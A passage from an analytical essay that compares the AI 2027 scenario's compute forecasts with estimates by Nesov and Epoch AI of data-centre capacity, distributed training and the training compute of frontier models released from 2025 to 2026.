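If the company instead spreads each copy over ten chips and gives it only ten conversations, each step reads 5.3 terabytes at ten times the speed, and each conversation gets about 1,350 tokens per second. A thousand chips then handle 1,000 conversations instead of 440,000, and their combined output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. Making each conversation 30 times faster therefore makes each token about 15 times as expensive. Nearly all the reading at this setting is of weights, so a model half the size would run about twice as fast on the same chips.

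A developer can serve users with less compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Dean expects OpenBrain to use distillation and better algorithms. He assumes that its best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters in early 2027 to 2 trillion at the end of the year while becoming far more capable. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could have distilled a larger GPT-5, so it is unclear how much serving costs influenced the model's size. Running the large model still takes compute during training, however, because it has to generate its own attempts in reinforcement learning.

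### How much compute AI research agents use

Dean assigns 4% of the company's compute to research automation in 2026 and 6% in 2027. For 2024, he estimated that OpenAI's models generated text for each employee for about 16 minutes a day. That amount has since grown greatly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 worth of agent output a day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. The top tenth used more than $7,000.

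OpenAI published newer figures in November in a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, and agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day. Running time includes time spent waiting for programs to finish, so it doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did.

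These prices allow a rough estimate of the share of compute that this usage takes. In 2025 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving its paying users and earned $13.1 billion, so each dollar of sales cost about 34 cents in compute. At that ratio, the median researcher's $2,400 took about $800 of compute a day. If the research organisation has 2,000 people, half of OpenAI's staff at the end of 2025, and everyone used the median amount, the total would be about $1.6 million a day. OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 comes to $137 million a day, so the researchers' usage would be about 1.2% of it.

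The average must be well above the median, because a few people use far more than the rest. If the average is two to five times the median, research automation takes 2.4% to 6% of OpenAI's compute. The size of the research organisation and the average are guesses, but the result is close to Dean's 4%.

His forecast may not hold for long. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures a growth rate consistent with the rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months. A fleet that grows 3.4-fold a year grows only about 11% a month, so continued doubling would push research automation past 6% within a few months. Spending at list prices could also rise faster than compute use if researchers switched to more expensive models. Dean expects the share to level off because the agents would run out of compute for experiments. OpenAI also says that compute limits research,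 and that it may become a more important limit as AI removes other bottlenecks. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, though its compute had also grown significantly.

### Progress without a larger final run

The best reply to the evidence on final runs is that the rest of a company's research compute also produces better models. Experiments lead to better algorithms, and synthetic data gives a model more to learn from. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI spent more on research compute, did a smaller final run and got a better model. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked at a leading company could reproduce its results for a fraction of the original cost. Much of the cost of a new model therefore goes to finding out how to train it. This argument also fits AI 2027, in which the company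 uses more compute on experiments than on training by the third quarter of 2027, and most of the progress comes from better algorithms.

OpenAI showed in the summer of 2026 how easily a company can move compute between uses. On 7 August, it restricted work on its new Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, while those for other models rose by 17%, making up for about 85% of the loss. By these figures, Astra-class models had only about a quarter of the compute in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Earlier restrictions had probably already reduced that share, but it suggests that even a flagship model need not take up most of a company's training chips.

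The reply is weaker where serving customers has reduced the compute available for research as a whole. Dean expected the leading company to use about 680,000 H100-equivalents for research and development in 2025. OpenAI's fleet averaged about 900,000, and half of that went to research and development, a third less than he forecast. If OpenAI divides its compute evenly again in 2026, its research and development will have 1.4 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, compared with his forecast of 2.8 million. At his growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, that would put its research compute four to seven months behind AI 2027, much less than the 17-month gap in final training runs.

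## What the data centres of 2025–2027 could train

A company's compute budget limits how many chips it can spare for training. The size of the largest data centres also limits a large pretraining run, because its chips must be close together or joined by very fast links. Since late 2025, outsiders have estimated this second limit site by site from satellite images and building permits.

### From a site's power to FLOP

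A bottom-up estimate starts with a site's IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts estimate it from above. Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that most of their cooling equipment stands outdoors, where analysts can count the units and fans in satellite images. The specifications of hundreds of cooling products show how much heat a unit of a given size removes. Then

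IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Epoch AI's model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow listed in a permit document converts to almost exactly the same figure.

The next step converts power into chips:

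number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × equipment overhead)

This overhead covers equipment other than the AI chips, such as ordinary processors and networking. It is about 1.74 for Nvidia's Blackwell racks, so each watt a chip draws requires another 0.74 watts for other equipment. If nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch AI infers the type from what the site's owner was buying about three months earlier. The training compute is then the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation.

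Nesov's LessWrong forecast contains a worked case for one gigawatt of Blackwell chips. A rack of 72 chips draws 140 to 180 kilowatts, and networking may add another 10%, so a gigawatt powers between 5,000 and 6,500 racks. Each Blackwell chip consists of two processor dies, which makes 730,000 to 930,000 dies. Nesov's real example is OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with about 800,000. Each die does 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits:

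800,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, and Nesov assumes 40% utilisation:

2 × 10^21 × 7.9 × 10^6 × 0.40 ≈ 6 × 10^27 FLOP

At 16-bit precision, the same chips would do half as many operations, about 3 × 10^27. Either way, the run uses about a million H100-equivalents for three months.

Epoch AI reports that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Its errors have mostly come from misreading the equipment. Analysts first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings have no visible cooling equipment. For Abilene, six sources gave estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, including cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

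Converting power to chips adds a smaller error. Epoch AI gives Abilene 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts, or 1.24 million per gigawatt, about a quarter more than Nesov assumes. Nvidia's product names can cause a larger error. A GB200 module contains two Blackwell chips, and Dean first read "100,000 GB200s" as 200,000 chips. He later conceded, commenting as romeo, that the phrase is ambiguous. Epoch AI has found that industry sources who quote such numbers usually mean single chips, so counting two chips per GB200 could double the estimated size of a cluster.

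These errors are small compared with those in the rest of the calculation, because satellite images don't show how long a run lasts, what precision it uses or how busy the chips are.

### Nesov's estimates for each year

Nesov applies the same method and assumptions to the largest pretraining run of each year, leaving out post-training.

| Year of model | Chips used for pretraining | Power | FLOP at 8 bits | FLOP at 16 bits |
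|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 150 MW | 6 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 200,000 H100s | 300 MW | 1.3 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | About 800,000 Blackwell dies | 1 GW | 6 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | About 2.4 million Blackwell dies | 3 GW | 2 × 10^28 | 10^28 |

The power figures rest on Nesov's guess about how companies divide their compute. He estimates that a leading developer had 1 to 2 gigawatts of its own or rented capacity at the end of 2025, and will have 3 to 4 at the end of 2026 and about 10 at the end of 2027. These estimates exclude chips that cloud companies use to sell access to the developer's models. He assumes that each year's pretraining run uses up to a third of the capacity available at the end of the previous year. His estimate for the end of 2027 fits the internal OpenAI forecast that Epoch AI reported. Since November 2026, Abilene has had about as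 many chips as his 2027 run needs.

The estimates grow about 3.2-fold a year from 2025 to 2028 and about 2.2-fold a year after that, reaching 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2031. Nesov expects growth to slow because he bases his estimates of later capacity on a forecast of the world's total AI compute, which grows more slowly than the leading developers' fleets have grown.

He also calculates the best model size for such runs. For a mixture-of-experts model that uses one-eighth of its parameters for each token, he takes the best ratio to be about 120 training tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, the 2027 run would train a model with 2.9 trillion active parameters on about 350 trillion tokens. He assumes that developers have at most 200 trillion tokens of distinct data, so he models a run that trains a model about a third larger and uses some of the data twice.

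This ratio casts doubt on Dean's guess that Agent-2 has 10 trillion active parameters. With 130 trillion training tokens, Agent-2 would have only 13 per parameter, compared with about 39 for Llama 3.1 405B. At Nesov's ratio, the same pretraining compute would suit a model of about 3.3 trillion active parameters. That model would be much cheaper to run, but training it would take about 400 trillion tokens, twice the distinct data that Nesov thinks exists.

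### The same runs in chip-months

Nesov's 2028 model and Agent-2 both use 2 × 10^28 FLOP, but Nesov counts 8-bit operations in a three-month pretraining run, while Dean counts 16-bit operations in a year of pretraining and post-training. The two are easier to compare in chip-months. One chip-month is one H100-equivalent working for one month, whatever its precision or utilisation.

| Run | Chips (H100e) | Months | All training (chip-months) | Pretraining only (chip-months) |
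|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0, to May 2025 | 240,000 | 8 | 1.9M | 1.0M |
| Agent-1, to February 2026 | 648,000 | 8 | 5.2M | 2.6M |
| Agent-2, to March 2027 | 1.9M | 12 | 23M | 9M |
| Nesov, 2025 | 100,000 | 3 | – | 0.3M |
| Nesov, 2026 | 200,000 | 3 | – | 0.6M |
| Nesov, 2027 | 1M | 3 | – | 3M |
| Nesov, 2028 | 3M | 3 | – | 9M |

The last column estimates pretraining's chip-months from Dean's yearly guesses about its share of the total. Agent-2 takes about 2.5 times as many chip-months in total as Nesov's 2028 model, but the same number for pretraining. Agent-1's pretraining is close to Nesov's 2027 run. Measured by pretraining, Nesov's forecast is about a year behind AI 2027 from Agent-1 onwards. The gap is wider at the start, because even his 2026 model uses fewer chip-months than Agent-0's pretraining had used by May 2025.

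Dean's 2027 run is larger than Nesov's mainly because it lasts longer. Nesov assumes that a million H100-equivalents pretrain his 2027 model at once, more than the average of about 760,000 that Dean's figures imply for Agent-2. But Dean's run lasts twelve months, which is longer than the nine-month limit Epoch AI has proposed and far longer than most recent pretraining runs.

### The exchange between Nesov and Dean

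Nesov and Dean had already compared their views in April 2025, in the comments on AI 2027. Nesov expected Nvidia's Rubin racks to follow its Blackwell racks by one and a half to two years and to be about twice as fast at 16 bits. He therefore thought a company that had built a one-gigawatt Blackwell site in 2026 would probably wait for Rubin before expanding. Such a site could do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP at 16 bits in three months. He expected companies to start training models on Rubin chips in late 2026 at the earliest, and more likely in 2027.

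Nesov therefore set a ceiling of about 10^28 FLOP at 16 bits, or 2 × 10^28 at 8 bits, for models of late 2026. Reaching it would take 2 gigawatts of Blackwell chips. For late 2027, he thought a company with 1 gigawatt of Rubin chips was very unlikely to exceed 10^28 FLOP at 16 bits, and one with 4 gigawatts was very unlikely to exceed 4 × 10^28.

Dean, writing as romeo, agreed with almost all of this. He had also estimated that Rubin would be about twice as fast as Blackwell for the same area of silicon, and his charts showed it coming into use in early 2027. He noted that his own projection put an early version of Agent-2 at 10^28 FLOP in late 2026. That figure, which Nesov had given as an upper limit, was thus an intermediate step in Dean's main projection.

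Nesov also thought companies would have less compute than Dean's smooth curve showed for several months, while they built the next generation of data centres. He added that Rubin Ultra, due about a year after Rubin, would have four times as many dies per rack, which gave companies a reason not to rush during 2026 and 2027. Dean agreed about Rubin Ultra, whose schedule he had not known when he wrote his forecast. But he said that by then AI in the scenario is speeding up research, which creates urgent demand for chips to run experiments and automated researchers.

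The largest site now draws about 1.25 gigawatts, well short of the 2 gigawatts that Nesov's ceiling requires. In three months at 40% utilisation, it could do about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP at 16-bit precision, slightly more than he expected from a one-gigawatt site and less than half of his ceiling.

### How long one site would need for 10^28 FLOP

Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, measured the largest sites by how many runs of GPT-4's size they could complete in a month at 16-bit precision. In December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23. Lee expected the Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. A run of 10^28 FLOP is 500 times as large as GPT-4's, so it would have occupied the whole Atlanta site for

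500 / 23 ≈ 22 months

and would occupy the Wisconsin site, at its expected size, for a little over two.

These times are probably too short. Epoch AI puts the Atlanta site at about 370,000 H100-equivalents at the time, so 23 runs a month would require the chips to run at about 47% of their 16-bit peak. At the 30% used in Dean's yearly budgets, the same site would complete about 15 runs a month and take 34 months to reach 10^28 FLOP.

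The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 3.3-fold a year, close to the 3.4-fold growth Dean projects for the leading company's whole fleet. The power record grows more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

The largest site by the latest figures is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put its power at 946 megawatts on 6 November, so it grew by almost a third within weeks. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projected in August that the site would reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2027.

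| Site | H100e | Months for 10^28 FLOP at Lee's rate | Months at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta, December 2025 | 370,000 | 22 | 34 |
| Stargate Abilene, November 2026 | 1.02M | 8 | 12 |
| Colossus 2, latest figure | 1.475M | 5–6 | 9 |
| Colossus 2, early 2027 (projected) | 1.8M | 4–5 | 7 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, end of 2027 (latest projection) | 889,000 | 9 | 14 |

All the figures in the table assume 16-bit arithmetic and a site devoted to a single training run. With 8-bit arithmetic, a run that Epoch AI would record as 10^28 FLOP would take half as long. But three companies use Colossus 2, and none of them is likely to have all of it for months at a time.

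The Wisconsin site has fallen behind Lee's forecast. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that it would be complete by September 2027, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projected completion in May 2028 with the equivalent of 4.5 million, after Microsoft changed its plans for the second phase to nine new buildings. At the end of 2027, the site would have only its first two buildings. At Lee's rate, they could complete about 55 GPT-4-size runs a month, a quarter of the number he expected.

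Another site could still reach Lee's total by then. In its data from June 2026, Epoch AI projected that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, about what 225 GPT-4-size runs a month would require. It also projected that the site would reach 990,000 by mid-November 2026. That would have put it third on Epoch AI's latest list of the five largest sites, but it is missing from the list. Meta's Prometheus site was due to pass a million in October and has 770,000. Abilene and Colossus 2 kept to their schedules. The record for the largest site has thus grown about as fast as forecast, though individual sites have often been late.

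Numerical precision also complicates the projections for the end of 2027 and later. Wisconsin's planned buildings have about 2.4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, twice as many as the existing ones, so Epoch AI must be assuming newer chips. If these are Rubins, much of their advantage comes from 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI uses to compare chips. At 30% utilisation, the finished site could do 10^28 operations in about six weeks at 8 bits, but would need about five months at 16 bits.

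### Training one model at several sites

A developer can also spread a training run over several campuses. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests calling this distributed training when a single organisation coordinates the work, while Epoch AI calls it decentralized training. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training text. Each site uses its part to calculate a gradient, which shows how to adjust every parameter. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients and apply the same update to their copies.

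Sites that train a model together must exchange updates quickly, because their chips may sit idle until the exchange ends. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt run at 23 American sites joined by a ring of fibre 4,800 kilometres long. The run would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens in about 100 days.

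Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size the extra text adds little to each update. Epoch AI extrapolates from a published result that this limit grows with the square root of the amount of training data, and gets about 1.1 billion tokens per batch. At that size, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. If the exchanges are to lengthen the run by no more than 5%, each must finish within about a quarter of a second.

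Limited bandwidth delays training across distant data centres more than distance does. Light in fibre takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres. Sending the gradients for 72 trillion parameters adds nearly 200 milliseconds, even over links that carry 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Such a network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

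A run like Agent-2's would need far less network capacity. On Dean's figures, its pretraining covers about 130 trillion tokens. By the square-root rule, the batch size would be about 280 million tokens, and the run would need about 460,000 updates. Over three months that leaves 17 seconds per update, so each exchange could take 0.85 seconds. The gradients for 10 trillion parameters at 16 bits each total 160 terabits, so the links would need to carry about 190 terabits per second, roughly the capacity of MAREA. A mixture-of-experts model with the same number of active parameters but eight times as many in total would need eight times the capacity, a quarter of what Epoch AI's example requires.

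Developers have already done this over shorter distances. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Google DeepMind also trained its first Gemini model in several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though the number of sites and the distances are unclear.

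Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fibre network that links the two Fairwater sites so they can train one model together. The company says it spread out because of the availability of land and power, and that such training now needs several data centres. Its account is promotional and doesn't name any model trained this way.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to turn to distant ones mainly when power runs short. Any link between sites can fail and interrupt the run, and laying fibre across state lines requires many permits. A future training method might also need more communication than long-distance links can carry. But companies can find a few hundred megawatts in many places more easily than several gigawatts in one, and utilities see less risk in smaller contracts.

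### Whether AI 2027 needs several sites

AI 2027 assumes that training is spread across several sites, since OpenBrain's network of 2.5 million H100-equivalents connects campuses across the country. Dean's totals also exceed what any single site could have supplied. According to the site data, the world's largest site averaged about 140,000 H100-equivalents during Agent-0's training and 370,000 during Agent-1's. If Colossus 2 grows as projected, the average during Agent-2's training will be about 1.2 million. Each figure is about 60% of the number Dean assumes was used to train that model.

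Post-training makes up much of the difference, and it is easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, chips at different sites can generate attempts separately and send back the results, without exchanging gradients every few seconds. Only pretraining needs tightly connected chips, and a single site could be used for it if the developer accepted a delay.

Agent-1's pretraining would take 2.6 million chip-months, or seven months on all of Fairwater Atlanta. OpenAI, a likely user of that site, could have started there in October 2025 and finished in May 2026, three months after the scenario's date for Agent-1. Agent-2's pretraining would take nine months on all of Abilene. If it began when the site reached a million H100-equivalents in November 2026, it would end in August 2027, five months after the scenario's date, and post-training might add to the delay.

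Training at several sites could recover most of that time. Abilene and the two Fairwater sites together have about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, enough to pretrain Agent-2 in about four months and finish in March 2027, the scenario's date. But OpenAI would need nearly all of these chips, including those Microsoft probably uses itself. It would also need a fast link between Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips, and Microsoft's private network.

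## The largest models actually trained in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, a company with the whole Abilene site to itself could have pretrained a model of Agent-1's size in less than three months. It is harder to tell whether any company has done so, because the leading developers keep the size of their training runs secret. Outsiders estimate it from chips, parameters, prices or test scores, and their estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of five.

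### How outsiders estimate a secret run

Estimates based on chips and training time are the most reliable. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on the training time, xAI's hardware, and public statements by the company and its founder, Elon Musk. Epoch gives this estimate its highest confidence grade, which still allows for an error of up to a factor of three in either direction.

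Counting six operations per parameter per token works well for open models, whose developers publish both numbers. For a closed model, outsiders often have only a rumour about the total number of parameters. They must then guess how many of them are active and how much text the developer used. Suppose a model has 10 trillion parameters and uses one in eight for each token. By Nesov's ratios, it needs about 120 training tokens for each of its 1.25 trillion active parameters, or 150 trillion tokens:

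6 × 1.25 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP

If the model uses only one parameter in thirty, Nesov's ratio rises to 240 tokens per active parameter, and the run takes 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The rumour is therefore consistent with two training runs that differ sevenfold in compute.

Prices are a weaker guide to training compute. The cost of processing an input token rises with the number of active parameters. A developer who doubles the active parameters should also double the training text, which quadruples the training compute. So if one model costs twice as much per input token as another, it may have taken up to four times the compute to train. This reasoning fails if profit margins differ or if newer chips make one model cheaper to run. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens for Claude Mythos Preview and later $10 for Claude Fable 5, and outsiders can't tell how much of that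 difference comes from the models' size.

When Epoch AI has no better evidence of a model's training compute, it estimates the compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the scores of models whose training compute it knows. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median. To test the method, Epoch AI left out each model with known compute in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. The largest model in the test was Llama 3.1 405B, which used less than a tenth of Grok 3's compute, so the method's accuracy for the largest training runs is unknown.

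Epoch AI doesn't apply this method to reasoning models, because their scores depend on more than the size of the training run. That excludes most of the leading models released since late 2024. For OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it judges only that training compute probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

### Grok 3 and GPT-4.5

xAI and OpenAI released Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, three months before Agent-0 finishes training in AI 2027. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, puts both at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or twice that if the companies trained with 8-bit numbers. He assumes that each company used about 100,000 H100s. His figure for Grok 3 is within a factor of about 1.5 of Epoch AI's at either precision.

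Epoch AI and Nesov disagree much more about GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores, and Nesov's 16-bit figure is nearly five times higher. The evidence from chips supports Nesov. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed ranges of chip counts and training times. At 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision, these give between 9 × 10^25 and 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, all above the benchmark estimate. The middle of the ranges gives about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

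The benchmark method probably underestimates GPT-4.5's training compute because the model scored poorly for its size. OpenAI's later GPT-4.1 performed better, according to Epoch AI, and many observers found GPT-4.5 disappointing. The method will underestimate the compute of any model that gained little from its extra compute.

Grok 3 was the larger of the two by Epoch AI's count, and it used a little less than half of Agent-0's 10^27 FLOP.

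### Grok 4 and GPT-5

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, only 9% more than Grok 3's, which is far less than the error in either figure. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Had the largest run grown about fivefold a year after Grok 3, in line with Epoch AI's trend, it would have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, twelve times Grok 4's compute.

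The record may be out of date, because Epoch AI's list of key findings from that month also named Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest data centre, with 700,000 H100-equivalents, when Epoch AI's own site data already showed larger ones. It is also incomplete, because it includes only models for which Epoch AI has an estimate. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives no estimate for any Google language model after Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though Google DeepMind may have had more chips than any other developer at the end of that year.

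OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training, which took less compute, had become a better way to improve a model. If GPT-5 had followed the earlier trend in training compute, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* AI 2027 gives Agent-0 the same compute, so the scenario assumed that OpenAI would train a model at that scale, which it did not do.

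### Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5

Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the same month that OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-5.5, then code-named Spud, about a month later.

In a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, Nesov estimates both models at about 10^27 FLOP, his figure for the largest pretraining run of 2026. That run would take three months on 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP at 8-bit precision. At 16-bit precision, the same H100s would do 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, about a sixth of Agent-1's 4 × 10^27.

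Nesov's calculation uses no information about the models themselves, so it can't distinguish between them. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for GPT-5.5, the same as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.7. Nesov took this as a sign that GPT-5.5 was in the same size class as Opus, below Mythos. He later said that GPT-5.5 might have reached 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP after all.

The number of chips Anthropic had limits how far Mythos could exceed Nesov's estimate. At the end of 2025, the company had about 720,000 H100-equivalents for research and development. Using all of them in one three-month run would have provided 2.2 million chip-months, 3.6 times Nesov's estimate. Agent-1's pretraining takes 2.6 million, so Mythos was almost certainly smaller than Agent-1, unless Anthropic trained it for much longer than three months.

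### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company told reporters that it had trained the model in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (AI chips) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, but declined to discuss the model's size or architecture (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

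Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added that the GPUs were Blackwells in linked racks of 72. The 100,000 chips are equivalent to 250,000 H100s. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) describes them as 100,000 server racks, which would hold 7.2 million chips, more than OpenAI's entire fleet.

The length of the run is less certain. *GPT 6*, a tracking page kept by an outsider, puts Astra's pretraining at about January to July 2026. The table gives the compute for three and six months on exactly 100,000 chips.

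| Training time and utilisation | FLOP at 16 bits | FLOP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, 30% | 5.9 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 3 months, 40% | 7.9 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 6 months, 40% | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^27 |

Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* relayed a rumour in August 2026 that Astra had about 10 trillion parameters. If one in eight were active, the training run would have taken about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which is in the middle of this range. The source of the rumour also said that a much larger model, code-named Doug, was due by the end of the year, but the tracking page gives Doug as Astra's own code name. At least one of these two sources is wrong, so the parameter count deserves little weight.

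If Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, as Brockman's remark implies, then GPT-5.5 used at most 100,000. If those were H100s, OpenAI used at most half as many as Nesov assumed, and three months of training took no more than about 6 × 10^26 FLOP at 8-bit precision. If they were Blackwells, his estimate could still be right.

OpenAI's largest training run grew by a factor of 2.6 to 5.3 in the 19 months from GPT-4.5 to Astra, assuming 3 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 40% utilisation for both models. That is 1.8-fold to 2.9-fold growth a year, well below the 5.1-fold growth between Agent-0 and Agent-2 in AI 2027.

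OpenAI's hardware for serving its models may be part of the reason. Nesov had expected the company to keep a smaller flagship model until it and Microsoft had built enough of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which he thought would happen in mid to late 2026.

Huang also said that OpenAI planned to bring 400,000 GPUs online next. That is about a million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the size of the Abilene site since November 2026. Pretraining on all of them for three months would use 3 million chip-months, slightly more than Agent-1's pretraining. If OpenAI began such a run as soon as the site reached that size, it would finish in February 2027, a year after Agent-1.

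### Claude Fable, Gemini 4 and Grok 5

Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and the newest Grok models have no published estimate comparable to the one for Grok 4. For Fable, the best clue is the price. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI charges the same for Astra as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the two companies' costs and margins were similar, the models would have roughly the same number of active parameters. But competition for the same customers could by itself explain the matching prices.

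Musk has made statements about Grok 5. The blogger alby13 (2026) reported in April that xAI was training seven models at once at its Colossus 2 site. The largest had 10 trillion parameters, twenty times as many as Grok 4.20, and Musk said its pretraining would take about two months. If the model took 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP at 8 bits, xAI would need about 105,000 Blackwell chips at 40% utilisation to finish in that time. The site now has more than five times as many, so Musk's two-month estimate is plausible.

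Outsiders know neither how many chips Gemini 4 was trained on nor the price of a comparable run, and Google trains on chips it designs itself. Google DeepMind had an estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Half of them could have supplied 2.4 million chip-months in three months, nearly enough for Agent-1's pretraining. Google is therefore the developer most likely to have kept pace with the scenario unnoticed, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

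### The lag behind AI 2027

The table below compares each model with the AI 2027 model due around the same date. The estimates for Mythos and Astra are in 16-bit operations, like Dean's. The last column gives the time between the real model and when the scenario's runs reached the same size. For dates before Agent-0, the calculation extends the scenario's 5.1-fold yearly growth backwards.

| Model and date | Estimated FLOP | AI 2027 model | Times smaller (range) | Months behind (range) |
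|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, Feb 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Agent-0, 10^27 | 2 (0.7–7) | 3 (5 ahead to 11 behind) |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | 0.6–3 × 10^26 | Agent-0 | 3–16 | 6–17 |
| Grok 4, Jul 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Agent-0 | 2 (0.7–6) | 7 (1 ahead to 15 behind) |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | Below GPT-4.5 | Agent-0 | More than 3 | 12 or more |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Feb 2026 | 6.5 × 10^26 | Agent-1, 4 × 10^27 | 6 (2–18) | 12 (5–20) |
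| GPT-6 Astra, Sep 2026 | 0.6–1.6 × 10^27 | Agent-1 | 3–7 | 13–20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4, Grok 5 | No estimate | – | – | – |

The ranges for Grok 3, Grok 4 and Mythos allow for an error of a factor of three in either direction. At the scenario's growth rate, a factor of three equals about eight months of growth, so a single estimate cannot establish a shorter lag. The range for GPT-4.5 comes from the two competing methods, and the range for Astra comes from uncertainty about the run's length and utilisation.

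The lag has nevertheless grown, from a few months in early 2025 to more than a year in 2026. Astra's estimated compute is close to Agent-0's, but Astra came sixteen months after Agent-0's date.

Part of the gap exists because Dean's totals include post-training and Nesov's estimates do not. Agent-1's pretraining takes about four times as many chip-months as Nesov's estimate for Mythos, and 1.7 to 3.5 times as many as Astra's run if OpenAI used its 100,000 GPUs only for pretraining. If post-training for Mythos and Astra took as much compute as Dean expected, both models would be closer to Agent-1 than they appear in the table, but still smaller.

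### The AI Futures Project's gradings

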